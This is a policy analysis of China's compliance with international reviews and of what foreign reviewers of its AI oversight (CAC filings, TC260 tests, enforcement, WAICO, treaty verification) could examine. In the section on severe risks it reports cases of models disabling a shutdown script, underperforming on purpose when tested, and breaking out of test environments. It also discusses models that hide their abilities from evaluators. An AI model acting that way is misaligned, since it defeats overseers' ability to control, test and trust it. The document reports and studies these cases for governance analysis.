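The reviews fit Johnston's account better. Under Xi, China has hosted two more IRRS missions, widened their scope, let the IMF publish harsher findings and passed a law that closes gaps the FATF identified. In the same years it stopped reporting its civil plutonium, refused the Wuhan audits and accepted a smaller share of human rights recommendations. These cases don't show a general retreat from review, but Kent's expectation of steadily deeper cooperation looks wrong.

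If China's new international institutions eventually came to offer what the older ones do, China would lose less by staying out of a Western-led review. Stephen and Scherzinger (2026), in *Is China Building a Rival International Order and How Would We Know?*, collected data on 93 international institutions that China helped to found between 1990 and 2024. Most are regional, but they increasingly cover trade, finance and security, and China no longer founds institutions together with the United States.

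That has not happened with money laundering. The Eurasian Group, which China helped found in 2004, evaluates its members against the FATF's own standards, so it extends the FATF's reach and does not give China a way to avoid it.

### The selection problem

China chose to join most of these regimes, presumably ones whose demands it expected to tolerate. Its good conduct inside them therefore makes China look more willing to join others than it is.

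*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so the board member decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments can keep a good compliance record by signing undemanding treaties.

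On this view, an agreement should be judged by how far it makes a government depart from what it would have done anyway. More demanding agreements need stronger enforcement. In the paper's model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, a short punishment for cheating can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. China's record in reviews is roughly consistent with this. China placed unwelcome duties on lawyers and estate agents under pressure from the FATF, which can punish, but has declined the IMF's larger requests.

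von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested for selection with data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found that countries making this promise were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. But von Stein found that the change came first. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. After allowing for whatever led countries to sign, von Stein concluded that the promise itself had little effect.

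Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract countries that are ready to comply and hold them to its terms later. They also disputed von Stein's statistics.

China's entry to the FATF shows why timing alone cannot tell us whether China joins reviews because it already complies with their standards. China passed its anti-money-laundering law before it joined, as von Stein would predict. But it needed the law to join, so the prospect of membership had probably already changed its behaviour.

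China's refusals are as informative as its acceptances, and a count of only the regimes it joined would leave them out. China reports to the UN Committee Against Torture, one of the bodies Kent studied, but when it ratified the torture convention in 1988 it rejected the committee's power to open inquiries. It has never joined the optional protocol that lets outsiders visit prisons. It also stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning landmines. According to Weiss and Wallace, who cite Johnston, the Chinese military wanted to keep using mines.

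A few cases reduce the worry, because China faced demands it had not chosen:

- The FATF rewrote its standards in 2012, five years after China joined, and began rating results as well as laws. China stayed and took its low ratings, though as a member it had a say in the new rules.
- The IMF changed its surveillance rules in 2007 over China's objections. Consultations lapsed for two years, but China came back and resumed publication.
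- The transitional review was part of the price of joining the WTO, and China would surely have refused it if offered separately.
- The UN created the Universal Periodic Review decades after the People's Republic took China's seat, and the review covers every member.

The first two cases suggest that China does not accept technical review only when the regime is easy. The other two suggest that China will attend a review it would not have chosen but won't be very open in it, although in the human rights review this may also be because the subjects are the most sensitive.

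### What best predicts participation

China is most likely to take part, and to cooperate once it does, when these conditions hold:

1. The reviewers ask how well officials do a civilian job, and leave alone the Party's right to rule, disputed territory and military secrets.
2. China would lose something definite by staying out, such as easier business for its banks. If it can refuse at little cost, it gets a say over scope and publication instead.
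3. Other large countries undergo the same review.
4. A Chinese agency can use the findings to gain money, staff or authority.

The conditions don't include influence in the reviewing body because it predicts so little by itself. The first condition is the best supported, since it fits nearly all the cases. The main exceptions are the lapse in IMF consultations and, if reporting counts as review, the end of the plutonium reports. The fourth condition is the least certain, because agencies have reason to look pleased with a review their government has already accepted.

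Eleven regimes are too few to test six explanations properly, since even six yes-or-no explanations have 64 possible combinations. The cases also aren't independent. The central bank handled both the FATF and much of the IMF's work, and IMF staff led the FATF's evaluation. The conditions tend to occur together too, since technical reviews usually apply to everyone and often have an agency's support.

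China will therefore probably join a review that meets all four conditions, and a review that meets none will probably run into trouble. Predictions about reviews that meet only some of the conditions should be much more tentative. The most useful test would be a technical review that China could refuse without consequences but whose report foreigners would control, a combination that none of the eleven regimes has.

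## What would reviewers of China's AI oversight have to examine?

A review team would have plenty to examine. By the end of October 2026, China's regulators had cleared 1,245 generative AI services for public use and had acted that year against thousands of apps and websites for breaking AI rules. But most of the binding checks concern what a model tells its users, and few concern whether it could escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon. Several agencies share regulatory powers, and reviewers would have no agreed international standard to apply.

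### Who has power over developers

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator. It wrote or co-wrote most of the AI rules, decides which services may open to the public and runs the enforcement campaigns. Its local offices handle applications and much of the policing. The CAC is also a Communist Party body, since it and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission are one organisation with two names. It also runs China's internet censorship.

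Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, an overview for lawyers, describes a system in which existing agencies each apply their own powers to AI:

| Body | Role in AI | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Rules, filings, content enforcement | Can hold up a launch, order changes, penalise a company or have its app removed |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes the industry, helps write standards and ethics rules | Some, partly through ethics review |
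| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy | Little over services already on the market |
| Ministry of Public Security | Fraud, cybercrime, illegal content | Criminal investigation |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Competition and consumer protection | Can penalise misleading claims and unfair competition |
| TC260 | Cybersecurity and AI safety standards | None of its own |

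TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Companies may legally ignore its recommended standards, but few do, because regulators use them to judge whether a company has complied with the law.

Reviewers would probably question the industry ministry's position, because the ministry both promotes AI and helps write the rules for it. IAEA teams looked for the same conflict of interest in nuclear power.

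The military and the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, also have a stake in AI policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The people who know how to test these models are mostly not the people with authority. The United States has much the same problem, since its main testing centre relies on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release.

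### From finished model to public service

The central rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A service must go through filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. The process works roughly like this:

1. The company assesses its service, or pays a specialist firm to do it. It checks the training data and the model's answers against TC260's standard and writes a report.
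2. It applies to the cyberspace office in its province. The application includes the assessment, the test questions and the list of keywords the service blocks. Officials put their own questions to the model and can send the company away to fix it.
3. The national CAC completes the filing and issues a number. "Filing" suggests that the company merely notifies the government, but it may not launch until this step is finished, so the number works much like a licence.
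4. A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model has an easier route. It registers with the local office.
5. The app must show users which filed model it runs on, with the number. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has also needed a label that people can see and a hidden one in the file's metadata, which the platforms that distribute it have to check.
6. After launch, the company must handle complaints and correct the model when it produces illegal content. Officials can require it to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

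Under older rules, providers of recommendation algorithms and of tools that generate images or voices must also file their algorithms, as the Chinese law firm Han Kun explains in an April 2026 guide. Companion services that imitate a human personality have had their own rules since 15 July 2026. The CAC issued those rules jointly with four other agencies, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

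The register is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 filed services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025. Ten months later the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC cleared 497 services in those ten months, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. A review team would want to know whether the number of people testing the services had grown as fast. IAEA teams repeatedly asked the same question about reactors.

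### What the standard tests

TC260 published its basic security requirements for generative AI in February 2024 and later turned them into a national standard. The 2024 version is unusually specific:

- Reviewers employed by the company read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. People check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable.
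- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer, which stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of business ethics, violations of others' rights and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. The political category is strict. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* notes that the Interim Measures require providers to prevent content that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image.

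The 2024 document also told developers to be careful with models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to watch for models that help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks.

Chinese officials are fairly open about some of the weaknesses. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said compliance testing still needed work. Wang wanted regular, professional tests for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of how well a model's safeguards hold up.

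### What the CAC punishes

The Interim Measures mostly leave fines to the existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning, order the company to correct the problem or suspend the service.

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI. Its targets included companies that skipped filing, did too little to check their content or failed to label it. In the first phase regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that in the second phase, regulators and platforms had by early September removed over 5.6 million items and acted against about 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps.

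The CAC described seven types of case from that phase, including videos that rewrote classic novels for clicks, fake disaster footage, face-swaps of celebrities, disturbing cartoons aimed at children and software for running fake accounts. The AI product itself was at fault in only one of the seven, in which chatbots' profiles and conversations contained sexual content and other material harmful to minors. None concerned weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting against its developer's instructions.

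Other authorities have brought cases too. In February 2026 the market regulator publicised five cases of unfair competition involving AI, Merits & Tree reported. A month earlier, an appeal court heard what the firm called China's first case in which providers of an AI service received criminal sentences, also over pornographic content.

This is active enforcement, and it would give reviewers cases to study. But the totals mostly count posts and accounts, so reviewers couldn't tell from them how often the CAC has turned down a major developer's model or made the developer retrain it.

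### Who checks for severe risks?

China's official thinking about severe risks has moved well ahead of its binding rules. The best example is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September. Specialist institutes, companies and a CAC technical centre helped write it under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Earlier versions came out in 2024 and 2025.

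The framework treats loss of control as a present concern. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. One of its principles is a commitment to keep AI under human control at all times.

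All of this is guidance that companies can legally ignore. The framework also raises a question about the filing tests, because if some models can hide their abilities from evaluators, a good score on prepared questions is weak evidence of what a model can do. Reviewers would want to know whether the CAC tests for hidden abilities.

The available evidence suggests that few Chinese regulators look beyond information security and content. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the ChinAI newsletter, summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing. By that account, the rules do not require developers to have experts regularly try to make their most advanced models misbehave. They rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on prompt reports to the government. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations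 around China's main AI conference, found that regulators focused on those same two areas and that Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter of compliance.

The closest binding rule is the ethics review in force since March 2026. Most AI projects go to a committee inside the organisation that runs them. Some high-risk projects, including highly autonomous systems used where a failure could endanger people, may also need review by outside experts. A reviewer would have to find out how many projects have reached the outside experts and whether the experts have ever stopped one.

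Bodies without regulatory powers do more of the technical work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its safety benchmark to cover severe risks in February 2026. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety standards. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities were building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers. The filing rules do not make a launch depend on CAICT's results.

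Concordia AI does its own monitoring of advanced models, and its *AI Safety in China* reported in the summer of 2026 that several had crossed a key threshold. A review team could ask the CAC what it did when it learned this. The answer would show more about how China oversees severe risks than any published rule does.

Reviewers would have to examine two gaps in the Interim Measures. The Measures exclude research and development that the public cannot use, so a company could train a very capable model and run it internally without filing anything. Because they regulate services, it is also unclear how far they cover a company that posts a model's weights online for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do.

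### The Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

The revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, and its new Article 20 is the law's first provision on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concluded that the article added no legal requirements. The article's main effect is to give later AI rules a firmer legal basis. The revision also raised the law's maximum fine to RMB 10 million (about $1.4 million) for the worst breaches, which may matter more to AI companies.

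China still has no general AI law. The legislature included one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft. Caixin reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up "basic and comprehensive" legislation. The legislature's leaders met on 4 November to send bills forward, but Xinhua's report on the meeting did not list a bill on AI regulation.

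Scholars have written several draft AI laws of their own. The one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. If the legislature adopted the idea of a dedicated regulator, a review team would have a single agency to deal with. A rival proposal from Nanjing University calls for a short law of principles, with details left to later rules, and might change little about how responsibilities are divided.

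### Why the safety association is not a regulator

Foreigners looking for a Chinese counterpart often turn to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others have set up.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews. It found that the China AI Safety and Development Association was a network of existing institutions, and that its main job was to represent China in discussions abroad and advise the government at home. Its members include CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, where the association has its address and telephone number. Its leading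 figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

CnAISDA cannot make rules, demand a company's data or delay a release. The British institute can't delay a release either, so the lack of legal power is not peculiar to China. The bigger difference is that the British and American institutes test advanced models themselves. As of 2025 CnAISDA did not, although some of its members did. Its leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish what CnAISDA's relationship with the government is.

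CnAISDA's experts could still help design the review's questions, because they understand the severe risks and know many of their foreign counterparts. But the filing records belong to the CAC, and reviewers who met only CnAISDA would learn what China's leading AI thinkers believe and very little about how officials supervise companies.

### Who would host the reviewers?

The CAC is the obvious candidate to answer reviewers' questions because it runs the filing system, but it could not answer all of them. Reviewers would also need to hear from the industry ministry about ethics review, the police about criminal cases, and someone above all three about who decides when they disagree. The foreign ministry led China's side in the first official AI talks with the United States, in May 2024, but it does not supervise developers.

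The central bank and the NNSA were reviewed even though they also shared duties with other agencies. But each clearly led on its subject and could prepare by assessing itself against an international standard that described its job.

The CAC also differs from those two hosts in its place in the Party and its role as censor. Anyone reviewing its performance would partly be grading how well it censors, and foreign regulators might well refuse to do that. They could leave political content out of the review, as the 2010 IRRS mission left out nuclear security, but the content rules are the part of the system with tests, pass marks and penalties. Without them, the team would mainly examine labelling, data protection, ethics committees and voluntary guidance.

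### A review without a standard

AI has no equivalent of the FATF's Recommendations or the IAEA's safety standards. Governments have not agreed on what an AI regulator must be able to do, which models it should test, or what result should stop a release. China endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019, but these are too general to judge whether a regulator has enough staff or strict enough tests. The international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, applies to organisations that develop or use AI and was not written to assess governments.

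Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a more specific proposal, a global framework for managing severe risks. Around 40 Chinese and foreign experts helped write it for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The framework has no more official force than any other expert report.

A review team could judge China by whether its officials apply its own rules. The G20's fuel subsidy reviews worked somewhat like this. A country with undemanding rules would do well under this approach, though. Framework 3.0 would be a tougher standard because it covers deception and loss of control, and Chinese officials could hardly call it foreign. But it wasn't written to assess regulators, so the team and its hosts would first have to turn its principles into questions with checkable answers.

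### What reviewers could see

Reviewers could check a good deal before travelling to China, because the rules, the standard, the framework and the list of filed services are all public. Some provinces also publish running totals. Guangdong had reached 266 filed services by 24 November 2026, according to Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). A team could download a few hundred Chinese apps and check whether each shows a valid filing number and whether the images it makes carry both kinds of label.

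Reviewers could also test some of the models. Where a developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model and ask it for help with a nerve agent. FATF assessors have no comparable way to test a bank. The result would apply only to the published version, since the Chinese app may have extra filters. It also would not show whether the CAC had run the same test.

Reviewers would have to learn most of what matters about the regulator through interviews. The CAC's notices list the services that passed, but not how many failed or gave up. Only officials could explain how often they refuse applications, whether provinces apply the standard equally strictly, how many people can test an advanced model, and what happens after a lab reports a dangerous result. Reviewers would want to interview developers separately, because a company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product has a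 strong incentive to praise the process in front of CAC officials.

Reviewers should also ask to watch a provincial office test a new model. This would be the closest equivalent to the IRRS teams' site visits with the NNSA's inspectors.

China would almost certainly withhold some material from reviewers. The Interim Measures require officials to protect the state and trade secrets they learn during assessments, which probably include training data and unpublished weights. The question banks would lose their value if developers could study them, and the keyword lists would show in detail what the Party does not want people to discuss. Military and intelligence uses of AI would be closed to reviewers, as the weapons programme was to the IAEA's teams.

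China would not be unusual if it kept its most sensitive tests secret. Asia Society notes that an American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of advanced models, on the reasoning that a published threshold could reveal what the government knows about attack and defence. In either country, reviewers could still ask, without seeing the test questions, whether such a test exists, who runs it, and which official has the authority to stop a release when a model fails.

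## Would China accept peer review of its AI oversight sooner than inspection?

China would probably accept a peer review of its AI regulators sooner than an inspection of its data centres, but it has not publicly offered to host either. In its main diplomatic statements on AI, it calls for testing, shared practices and respect for sovereignty, and does not mention outside checks on governments. China has precedents for nearly every stage of an invited review. Foreign inspectors have visited hundreds of Chinese chemical plants, but there is no known case of foreign officials checking what a Chinese company's computers were doing.

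### What China has said

Xi Jinping announced China's basic position, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in October 2023. Its sovereignty clause asks countries to respect one another's laws when they supply AI products abroad, and the Chinese version adds that suppliers should accept the host country's legal jurisdiction. An American company selling a chatbot in China would have to obey Chinese law, just as a Chinese company in Brazil would have to obey Brazilian law. The clause does not cover whether foreigners may examine how a government regulates its own developers, although a Chinese diplomat could easily interpret it broadly enough to keep them out.

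The Initiative also calls for testing AI according to its level of risk, and for developers to build systems "that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced". It does not specify who would review them. China wants governments to share best practices "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", and it supports UN discussions about an institution to govern AI. China resubmitted the Initiative to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025, as *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), so the position is still current.

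China came closer to the idea of peer review in July 2024, when the Shanghai Municipal Government (2024) published the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* during China's main AI conference. Its signatories agree to share "policies and practices of AI testing, assessment, certification and regulation" with international organisations and professional institutes. Peer review would go further, because reviewers ask their own questions and write down what they think of the answers, while a government that only shares its practices chooses what to show.

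The next step came a year later, in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The 13-point plan lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. It proposes a system for testing AI risks, more sharing of information about threats, and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results without repeating the tests. The plan mentions it only briefly, as a way to help developing countries.

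Mutual recognition could lead to peer review, because a regulator has little reason to accept foreign test results unless it knows the testers are competent. In laboratory accreditation, national bodies, including China's, already send teams to evaluate one another and, on that basis, accept reports from each other's laboratories. The Associated Press of Pakistan's *Can China’s Artificial Intelligence governance experience travel?* lists foreign regulators' trust in Chinese test reports as one of the practical hurdles. It also describes a small precedent from the private sector, in which the Swiss-based auditor SGS certified Huawei's management of AI across nearly 100 sites worldwide in March 2026. Huawei sought that audit itself, so it shows commercial interest in foreign approval but is weak evidence of what the government would allow.

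China has also declined to back several international texts on AI. The Jamestown Foundation notes that in 2024 China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights and refused to endorse a blueprint on military AI at a summit in Seoul. Human rights and military AI are the two subjects on which one would expect China to be most guarded. China and the United States both stayed out of another declaration on military AI in early 2026.

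### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in the city. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, before any other signatory. By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson.

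Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, build skills, align rules and technical standards, share best practices, encourage open-source development, and work with the UN and other organisations. None of these functions involves reviewing members' regulators or inspecting anything.

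China has presented this light touch as an attraction. When the agreement was signed, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that WAICO would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development, and that members would work on the basis of sovereign equality. The foreign ministry's spokesperson said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

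WAICO could still host voluntary peer reviews, since sharing best practices is among its functions. China would have no formal veto over them. Members decide by consensus where possible and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the members. If all 38 founding members ratified, a meeting of 26 could take a decision with 18 votes. In practice, members would be unlikely to force a review on the country that founded and houses the organisation, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

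The larger difficulty is who the reviewers would be. Few WAICO members have companies that build the most advanced models, so they have little experience supervising such companies. Many also want Chinese technology or training. A review by these governments might resemble the friendlier parts of China's human rights review, with delegations praising what they were shown. According to Magliveras, WAICO can also accept money from companies if its Council approves and the money does not distort its work. Reviewers of AI regulators would need a stricter rule.

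### The talks between Xi and Trump

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). An incident channel lets one government quickly warn or question the other, but gives it no right to check the answer.

Xi and Donald Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase China has used in nearly the same form since 2023. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with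 AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks.

The two governments have a channel for talks, a phrase they both use, and a spoken promise that only one side has described. Neither has publicly proposed that outsiders check how the other keeps AI under control. China has therefore not rejected peer review or inspection in these talks, and may never have had to respond to a concrete proposal for either.

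### Proposals that borrow from other fields

Researchers have been more specific than governments. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that a new international organisation should certify countries rather than companies. Each government would license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that supervision met agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

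The proposal draws on the FATF and on the bodies that set rules for aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The United States separately restricts airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. Both checks assess the regulator, so they are closer to peer review than to inspection, but they carry a penalty.

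Losing markets as a penalty would hurt Chinese companies, which sell AI services and goods made with AI all over the world. But China's own market is so large that many governments would hesitate to join a scheme that cut them off from it. The threat to withhold chips is also weaker than in 2023, because the United States already restricts China's access to the best ones. Offering to relax those restrictions might now achieve more than threatening to tighten them. The scheme also assumes that governments, including China's, can first agree on minimum standards, which they have not done.

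*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, described six ways to verify a treaty on AI by checking how someone uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology still had to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat. Whistleblowing has a weakness too, because an engineer who told foreigners about a secret military project would risk prison in China or the United States.

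Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went furthest, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how they are used. Much of the plan covers verification because they assume that the two countries do not trust each other. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

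This research helps work out what China would have to allow, but it is not evidence that China would allow it. The verification proposals mostly assume that China has already signed a treaty. The proposal by Trager and colleagues requires less access, because national regulators would remain responsible for entering companies and examining models.

### Two visits compared

Suppose the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) invites 20 foreign regulators to spend 12 days reviewing its filing system for generative AI, on the model of an IRRS mission. Before they arrive, the CAC assesses itself against a list of questions both sides have agreed on. The team first meets the CAC, the industry ministry and the police in Beijing. Some members then go to a provincial office to watch officials test a new model, while others interview developers without officials in the room.

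The team also picks 30 of the 1,245 filings at random and follows each one from application to approval. If all 30 contain a complete record of the required tests, the reviewers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of all filings lack one. They won't know whether the tests would detect a dangerous model, and a well-forged record would fool them.

Suppose instead that China and the United States have signed a treaty that requires each government to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations before it begins. China has declared a data centre with 20,000 chips. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run uses perhaps 40% of that capacity. The site therefore does about 8 × 10¹⁸ useful calculations a second, and would need about 145 days to reach the reporting threshold.

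Inspectors can count the chips to learn how quickly the site could break the treaty. To learn whether it has, they need to know what the chips have been running for the past five months. That requires either the operator's logs, which someone could alter, or monitoring equipment installed in advance. They would also need to make sure the company had not split the work among several sites.

| Step | Review of the filing system | Chinese precedent | Inspection of the data centre | Chinese precedent |
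|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The government asks for a team | IRRS missions in 2010, 2016 and 2025 | The treaty grants access in advance | Routine chemical inspections |
| Access | Filing records and a live test | IRRS teams watched the regulator's inspectors; none known for records picked at random | Chips, logs and perhaps monitoring devices | Inspectors enter declared chemical plants; none for examining computers |
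| Interviews | Officials and developers | FATF assessors met more than 900 people, including bankers | Engineers at the site | Chemical inspectors may question plant staff |
| Report | Findings and recommendations, after the host corrects errors | All three IRRS missions | Whether the declaration was true | Chemical inspection reports |
| Publication | China decides | IRRS reports of 2010 and 2016 | The treaty decides | None for a report on a single site |
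| Follow-up | A second team checks progress | The 2016 IRRS mission | Repeat visits, and a procedure for breaches | Repeated chemical inspections; none known for a finding against China |

Almost every step of the review has a good precedent. The exception is random selection of records, and the CAC might well offer files it had chosen itself instead. Reviewers could then describe how the procedure is supposed to work, but not estimate how often officials follow it.

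China already lets foreign officials into private factories at a few days' notice to check whether its declarations are true, which is a precedent for AI inspection. But inspecting a data centre could expose more commercial secrets. A chemical inspector can test a sample for a banned substance without learning the company's whole business, whereas a data centre's logs could show which customers use it, what they are building and how well their methods work. Even in a chemical weapons challenge inspection, the host may switch off its computers to protect secrets, but inspectors at a data centre would need to examine the computers themselves.

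### Why the record favours review

China has several reasons to prefer peer review to inspection. It could keep weapons research and the most sensitive tests outside the review's scope, keep the final report private and face no formal penalty. China has valued such terms when it could refuse a review with few consequences, and it would be free to refuse this one.

A review would also take less time to arrange than inspection, because a ministry can invite a team without a treaty. IRRS hosts usually ask two or three years ahead, however, and AI reviewers would first need an agreed set of questions. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before it opened for signature in 1993, and it took effect four years later. An AI treaty might move faster if a serious accident frightened both countries, but negotiators would still have to agree on which computing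 it covers, who inspects it and what happens to a government that cheats.

Some Chinese officials would gain from a peer review. The CAC could use the findings to ask for more technical staff, as the nuclear regulator did. China also wants other governments to adopt parts of its AI rules, and has promised 5,000 training places on AI for developing countries over five years. A credible foreign report on how the rules work would help persuade them. An inspection would not benefit the CAC in these ways.

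If foreigners proposed both peer review and inspection, China would have fewer reasons to refuse peer review. That does not make a review likely in the near future.

### Objections to carrying the record over

#### AI is closer to military power

AI developers may hold secrets about the next generation of weapons, which bank supervisors do not, because the same model can help a hospital, a hacker or an army, and one data centre can serve all three. Nuclear safety is a partial precedent, since it also borders on a weapons programme and China let in the IRRS teams after leaving the military side out. The military side is harder to leave out of an AI review, because a nuclear power station is physically separate from a warhead factory, while military users of AI may need only an account.

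The objection is much stronger against inspection than against peer review. Reviewers can ask whether a sensitive test exists without seeing the results, whereas inspectors of a shared data centre might come across military work just by checking that nobody was exceeding the limit. The military connection would also narrow a peer review. The CAC may refuse to discuss the tests that foreigners care about most, and reviewers could then report in detail only on less sensitive subjects such as content labels.

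#### There is no grey list for AI

China accepted the FATF's terms because staying out would have hurt its banks. Nobody can threaten its AI companies with anything comparable, so there is little reason to expect China to accept an FATF-style review of AI soon, with no power to stop the review or suppress the report. The lack of such a threat is a weak reason to doubt that China would accept a milder review, since it has hosted three IRRS missions even though it faced no penalty for refusing.

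Commercial pressure could partly make up for the missing penalty. Chinese models accounted for more than half of global use in February 2026, measured by the amount of text processed, according to figures cited by the Jamestown Foundation. Foreign banks and hospitals may eventually want evidence that someone competent supervises those models. But many of the most popular ones are free to download, and cautious buyers are not driving that demand. Chinese developers currently seem to have little trouble winning foreign users without any outside review of their regulator.

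#### Trust has fallen

American export controls are meant to keep the best AI chips out of China. In the 2023 Initiative, China opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and it has repeated the complaint in other forums. American accusations have added to the strain. In February 2026 the developer Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used many fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train on them to copy the models' abilities, a practice known as distillation. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of the same thing, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026).

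Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether an American reviewer would pass on what he learned to the people who write the export controls. The earlier reviews suggest that bad relations do not necessarily prevent a review. The FATF's assessors arrived in Beijing on 9 July 2018, three days after the first large American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. In 2025 an American regulator took part in the IRRS mission during another trade war. However, AI reviewers would be examining something the two governments are fighting about, which neither of those teams did.

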